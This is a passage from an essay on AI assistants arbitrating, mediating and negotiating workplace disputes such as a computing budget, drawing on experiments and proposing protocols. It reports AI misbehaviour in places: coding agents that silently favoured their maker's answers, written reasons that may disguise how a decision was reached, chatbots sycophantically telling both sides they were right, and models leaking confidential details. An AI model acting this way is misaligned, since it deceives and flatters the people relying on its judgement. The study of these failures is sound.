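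The prediction about feelings is doubtful. In the second bail experiment, a hearing before an algorithm raised fairness ratings by 0.23 points and one before a human raised them by 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes Fuller's point more serious, because people's satisfaction with a hearing is then poor evidence that anyone considered their arguments.

Parties can examine the reasons for a decision and appeal it, instead of relying on how legitimate it feels. Both safeguards are worth having, but reasons are easier to fake than they seem. In the experiments, a decision counted as understandable if it followed a flowchart, so anybody could repeat the steps and see how a change in the facts would alter the result. A language model's written reasons don't allow this. They may be a plausible defence of a conclusion the model reached in some other way. For example, the coding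 agents that favoured their own maker's answers mostly gave no sign of it.

The organisation can test whether a party's argument made a difference by running the same file through the assistant again without that party's statement, which is hardly possible with a human arbitrator. Suppose x varies by about one unit between identical runs. If removing A's statements from 40 past disputes changes x by no more than that, A's hearings were a sham, however considerate the replies. If it moves x by an average of six units in B's favour, A's arguments counted even in the disputes A lost.

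An assistant could also respond to A's statements for bad reasons, such as their length or confident tone. The organisation could check for this by replacing A's statement with an irrelevant one that is equally long and confident. A good assistant would treat the altered file much as it treats a file with no statement from A.

An appeal is useful if the person who hears it can change the result and doesn't simply defer to the assistant. A manager who reads the assistant's reasons first is in the same position as the human arbitrator with a draft award. It would be safer for the manager to read the evidence and write down a figure before seeing the assistant's. The manager would then have an independent opinion to compare with the award, and A would have more reason to believe the appeal was real.

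Appeals also affect the bargaining. If appealing had no drawback, the loser would always appeal, and the heads would bargain based on the decision they expected from the manager, not the assistant. The organisation could limit each head to one appeal a year, or allow appeals only when a head can name a fact that the assistant overlooked. The second rule suits an assistant that shows its summary to both heads before deciding, because a head who approved the summary can't later complain that it left something out.

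## Which lessons carry over to an AI decision-maker

Most of the evidence on how arbitration affects bargaining comes from human arbitrators or from computers that drew random numbers. Applying it to an AI assistant that weighs evidence takes an argument with five premises:

1. The principals can bargain before the assistant rules.
2. They can roughly foresee how it will rule.
3. They adjust their requests to what they foresee.
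4. The ruling stands.
5. The dispute is about a quantity on one scale, such as x.

If all five premises are true, department heads A and B are in much the same position as a union and a city. The assistant's rules should then affect what they ask for and whether they settle, because none of the premises requires the arbitrator to be human. But in many workplace disputes, at least one premise will be false.

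### Testing the premises

The computing budget case satisfies the first premise if A and B learn about their conflict two weeks before the assistant has to set x. If two nurses ask the assistant for the only free porter within a minute of each other, they have no time to bargain and may not know about each other's requests. The parties could not bargain in the instruction-following test by Yang and colleagues either, because the model answered everyone in a single turn. In such cases the dispute rate is meaningless, and only the quality of the decision matters. An organisation can sometimes make the premise true by having the assistant tell both people about the conflict and wait before deciding.

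Once the AI has given reasons for ten quarters of budget decisions, the heads can probably predict the eleventh, unless the developer has just replaced the model. The Lemon disputes showed that a new version can rule differently on the same files. If the heads know about the change, they may have more reason to settle because they are all unsure how the new model will rule. If they don't know, they will bargain based on what the old model would have decided, even though the new one will make the decision.

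A person has an obvious reason to inflate a request to an AI assistant that is about to divide a budget. But two colleagues who entered their working hours in a shared calendar last year were not arguing for anything, so an assistant scheduling their meeting can take the entries at face value. That may change, because if people notice that the assistant never books over blocked hours, they will block more of them. No published experiment seems to have measured how people adjust their requests to an AI arbitrator, so the premise that they will do so rests on the incentive and on the evidence from human arbitrators.

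The fourth premise holds for the budget if the cluster enforces the shares automatically, but it is less certain where a court can intervene. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI.

A manager can also sometimes overrule the assistant's ruling. Suppose the assistant would set x at 60, the manager would set it at 50, and the manager steps in three times out of ten. The average result is 57, and the heads should bargain around that figure. The theory still applies, but the heads have to predict two decision-makers instead of one.

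### Safety questions, larger groups and absent parties

The fifth premise fails for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the factory had not given its safety officer the final say, and the assistant had to decide whether the metal press runs tonight. There is no answer between yes and no, so conventional and final-offer arbitration would give it the same two choices.

The officer and the production manager can exaggerate the facts, even though they can't exaggerate their demands. Suppose an idle night costs $20,000 and an accident would cost the equivalent of $5 million. The press should stay idle if the chance of an accident is above 0.4%. If the manager puts the chance at 0.1% and the assistant averages that with the officer's estimate, the officer can stop the press by claiming a chance above 0.7%. The lessons about truthful reporting therefore carry over to safety questions, but the comparison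 of formats doesn't.

A settlement may also be the wrong goal. The manager and the officer could agree to run the press tonight in return for a longer inspection next week, but the machine's operator would bear the risk of injury. The usual argument for settlements is that the parties know their own business best, but that doesn't justify letting them endanger someone else.

The same problem arises whenever a dispute affects people who give the assistant no instructions. If a hospital's head of nursing and its finance director agree on a rota with fewer night staff, the procedure has worked, judged by dispute rates, but patients may be worse off. Similarly, residents of the New Jersey cities in Mas's study weren't parties to the police pay disputes, but their police solved fewer crimes after losing. A strong incentive to settle can harm the patients, because the assistant might have given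 their interests some weight and the two managers might not. One proposal is to set limits, such as a minimum number of nurses on each ward, on both settlements and the assistant's decisions.

With three or more principals, the organisation has to decide who must agree to a settlement. If any two heads can settle, A and B could take 45 units each and leave 10 for a third head, C. If everyone must agree, each additional head makes a refusal more likely. If each head independently refused a reasonable settlement one time in ten, two heads would fail to settle 19% of the time and five would fail 41%.

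The final-offer results depend on having two offers with a single midpoint, so they don't extend directly to three offers. The conventional format is easier to extend, because each head can still compare a certain share with a risky one. Models also do worse with larger groups. In Muses-Bench, adding participants lowered the success rate in scheduling meetings and increased the number of turns.

### Rehearsing against the arbitrator

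B can privately and repeatedly ask the assistant how it would decide a case, which a union can't do with its arbitrator. If the organisation forbids this, B can ask a public version of the same model.

A commercial service already offers something similar. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator for construction disputes, which gives one party a simulated decision based on the same reasoning as the association's AI Arbitrator. That party submits both sides' arguments, according to the *Resolution Simulator* page. The association suggests using the simulator to develop a negotiation strategy, among other purposes.

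Accurate rehearsals would make the assistant more predictable, so the heads would have less to fear from a ruling but would also be less likely to be over-optimistic. Rehearsals based on one-sided files are more likely to cause disputes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* warns that a tool like the simulator may reinforce the submitting party's account of the dispute. If A and B each heard privately that they had the better case, both could become too optimistic to settle.

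Chatbots often side with both parties. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) described 1,000 everyday conflicts to four chatbots, presenting each side in a separate conversation. In the consumer interfaces, the chatbots told both sides they were not at fault in between 21% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 45% (ChatGPT-5.3) of conflicts. DeepSeek did this in 43% of conflicts in its consumer interface, but in 82% in its interface for programmers. An organisation should therefore test the version its staff will use. These questions were about blame, though, and a model that avoids blaming anyone might still give both heads the same estimate of x.

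Flattery can also make people less willing to compromise. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or did not. On seven-point scales, those who received endorsements rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, so a head who received flattering previews might not suspect a problem. Everyone in the experiment talked to an AI, so the results don't show whether private consultation with a candid model hardens positions.

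B could also use rehearsals to search for the most persuasive wording. Suppose x varies between wordings of B's case with a standard deviation of 2 units. The best of 20 wordings would then gain B about 3.7 units on average in rehearsal. If half of the variance came from random differences between runs, only about 1.9 units of that gain would remain in a real decision. A could do the same, and the two gains might cancel out, but the assistant would then be judging two optimised files from heads who had each learned which facts to leave out.

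The Stockholm arbitration institute, the SCC, offers a preview if both parties agree to it. According to Wolters Kluwer, a human expert hears both sides and gives a reasoned, non-binding assessment within 21 days. A shared assistant could similarly give previews only on a file that both heads had seen, and show the result to both. This proposal wouldn't prevent private rehearsals on another copy of the model, but it would give the heads a common estimate to compare with their private ones.

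### AI agents that bargain for their principals

A and B could each send an AI agent to negotiate for them, and leave the shared assistant to decide only if the agents failed to agree.

AI agents almost always reach a deal when nobody will decide for them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the level of demand bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Each extra round carried a penalty, so the delay reduced the two sides' shared gain by 21% to 34% of the maximum possible.

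Delay probably matters less for two department heads, because their agents can exchange several offers within a minute. The agreement rate also doesn't reliably predict what would happen if an arbitrator were available. In laboratory experiments, dispute rates among human bargainers roughly tripled when an arbitrator would decide for them if they disagreed, and agents with the same fallback might also hold out more.

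A high agreement rate is not always good for the principals. The weakest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while mid-tier models did so in 0.6% and the strongest models never did. Similarly, A's agent could accept x = 65 when A could expect about 50 from the assistant. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. A similar check could block any settlement that is worse for either head than a limit that head had set in advance.

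The terms may also depend on things unrelated to the budget. Among the factors varied in Liang and Xu's experiments, the patience that the prompts assigned to the agents explained 90% of the variation in how they split the gains. B might therefore gain by telling B's agent to act as if it could wait all month. The choice of model also mattered. When each company's models negotiated with one another, buyers got 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

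Other work from the past two years points to similar weaknesses. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better terms. Opening offers largely determined the final agreements. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that models tended to concede to win acceptance, whereas people tended to insist on fair exchanges.

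The main argument for settlements is that the parties can use information that only they have. If the agents' opening offers and prompts determine the settlement, much of this advantage is lost, even if the dispute rate is close to zero. To keep it, the heads would have to tell their agents about delayed projects and spare capacity, and the agents would have to turn those facts into trades. Current evidence gives more reason to doubt the second step than the first.

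### Mediation before a decision

An AI could also help the heads reach agreement before anyone imposes a figure. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with untrained human mediators and with no mediation. Each of the 164 participants played a seller in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. They argued about a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies.

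Negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell after the AI mediator intervened, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale. It did not fall significantly after human mediators' messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened. Another model scored the emotions. Its scores agreed moderately with people's ratings for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. When the two sides had different priorities, and so more to gain from a trade, pairs with an AI mediator seemed to do better than those with a human one, but this interaction narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The analysis also left out the unmediated disputes, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator creates more joint gains than no mediator. The AI did suggest trades at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the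 human mediators.

Talks broke down in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. AI mediation may therefore make a dispute calmer without making it much more likely to settle. The human mediators in this experiment were crowd workers, and trained mediators might have done better.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes an earlier system, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), which gathered the private opinions of people who disagreed and drafted consensus statements. Participants preferred these to a human mediator's statements, and the groups moved closer to agreement. But supporters give up very little by endorsing a statement, whereas every unit of computing that A concedes is a unit A's team can't use.

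Yang and Nyarko tested an AI mediator with pairs of people negotiating the sale of a web domain. In one condition, after the pair had negotiated, the AI interviewed each side confidentially and proposed a revised contract. The revision replaced the original only if both sides accepted it, which they did in 65 of 75 pairs. The AI left the price unchanged in all but two proposals and added terms such as payment dates and help with the transfer. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the AI. Some of the difference may have come from the attention people received in the interview, because the other pairs had nothing comparable.

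The timing gave people a reason to be candid. A buyer who needs the domain before a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still negotiable, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the contract fixes the price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite earlier theoretical work showing that adding a mediator doesn't by itself make self-interested parties disclose more.

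### When the mediator may later decide

A mediator who can later impose a result gives the parties a new reason to hide things. Suppose A could manage with five units fewer than A has asked for. Telling the mediator might lead to a trade worth three units to A, such as extra computing next quarter. But if mediation fails and the same assistant then sets x, it might take the five units. A gains by disclosing only if

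3p > 5(1 − p),

where p is the chance that mediation succeeds. In this example, p has to be above 62.5%. B, meanwhile, would be happy to disclose anything that strengthened B's case, so the mediator would get a biased selection of facts from each side.

The power to decide also changes how the heads interpret the mediator's suggestions. If the assistant suggests x = 55, A may take this as a preview of the award and accept it out of fear. A mediator with this power could achieve a high settlement rate without finding better terms. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern, called "surface-level consensus", in simulated mediations of 330 real civil disputes. Models played the mediator and all the parties, so this is weak evidence about people.

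The SCC's procedure allows the parties to appoint the expert who assessed their dispute as the arbitrator, Wolters Kluwer notes. A human expert can't forget what she heard during the assessment, but an organisation could use one copy of an AI model as mediator and another as arbitrator, and keep the mediation record from the second copy. The heads would get the same judgement on the evidence, without the risk that what they told the mediator in confidence would influence it. Nobody appears to have tested this. The proposal should rely on technical separation rather than an instruction to keep secrets, because models in Muses-Bench often leaked more as conversations went on.

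Mediation could also come after the decision, as it came after the agreement in Yang and Nyarko's experiment. The assistant would set x, and a confidential mediator would then look for trades both heads preferred. A could reveal spare capacity without affecting this quarter's award. But the heads will face each other again in three months, so they would still need to trust that the information stayed out of the next decision.

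### Five protocols for the computing budget

An organisation could let A and B resolve their dispute in at least five ways. All five are only proposals when an AI is involved, because no published study seems to have compared them using an AI that decides real budgets.

- **Averaging:** the assistant sets x at the average of the two requests.
- **Free decision:** the assistant weighs the evidence and sets any figure.
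- **Final offers, then talks:** the heads exchange binding offers on Monday and can negotiate until Friday. If they don't settle, the assistant chooses one of the offers.
- **Mediation, then decision:** an AI mediator tries to find a settlement, and the assistant makes a free decision if that fails.
- **Default with appeal:** x is 50 unless the heads agree on another figure or one of them appeals to a human manager, who then decides.

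The predictions in the table assume that the heads slightly dislike risk, have accurate expectations and can use the assistant for free. The fair figure again has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Protocol | Predicted requests | Incentive to settle | Main failure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 and 100 | None from risk, since x will be 50 | Ignores the evidence | Strong in theory |
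| Free decision | Exaggerated if requests carry weight | Small, and smaller if the assistant is predictable | Makes disputes cheap | Moderate, from human and computer arbitrators |
| Final offers, then talks | About 40 and 60 | Small, but both heads see what they could lose | May impose a figure the assistant considers wrong | Mixed, from a few laboratory experiments |
| Mediation, then decision | As for a free decision, with selective disclosure | Possible trades, plus the risk of an award | Heads hide facts if the mediator may decide | Weak for the combination |
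| Default with appeal | Realistic between the heads, exaggerated to the manager | Depends on the cost of appealing | Can preserve a bad default | Weak, mostly from theory |

Averaging is the easiest option to rule out because the heads would get x = 50 every quarter, which the organisation could achieve without an assistant or requests.

The free decision makes the best use of the assistant's judgement, as the comparison of New Jersey's two formats suggested. The biggest worry is that a free and immediate decision leaves the heads little reason to talk. A short waiting period would help. If waiting were as bad for each head as losing one unit, the contract zone would widen from 2 units to 4.

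Final offers have a clearer advantage if AI agents do the bargaining. Agents' deals depend heavily on opening offers, so each head would otherwise have a reason to tell their agent to open with an extreme demand. When offers are binding, an extreme one is risky because the assistant might choose the other head's offer. This is an inference from separate studies. The assistant may also still have to impose a figure it considers wrong.

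Mediation adds most when the heads value different things, because a mediator could then find a trade between quarters that a decision on this quarter's x would miss. If both heads only want more units now, they have little to trade.

Under the default with appeal, the manager affects the result even if nobody appeals. Suppose both heads expect the manager to set x at 65, and an appeal would take time worth five units to each of them. B would accept anything above 60 and A anything below 70, so they should settle between 60 and 70. If the time were worth 20 units to each of them, it would outweigh the 15 units B could gain by appealing, and x would stay at 50.

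This protocol is also the easiest to adapt to disputes that don't meet the premises. The factory could keep the press idle by default until someone persuades an accountable person that it is safe to run. The hospital could let nurses appeal a rota their managers agreed on. Neither change requires the assistant to weigh a production target against an injury.

For A and B, the evidence best supports a free decision with reasons and a short waiting period. Adding a mediator whose records the deciding copy can't read is worth trying, but there is little evidence so far that it would increase settlements.

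An organisation with enough pairs of department heads could assign each pair a protocol at random and compare the results. It would need about 80 pairs per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the settlement rate from 60% to 80%. It should also ask people with no stake in the budgets to judge a sample of the outcomes, because a protocol could increase settlements by making the more cautious head give in.
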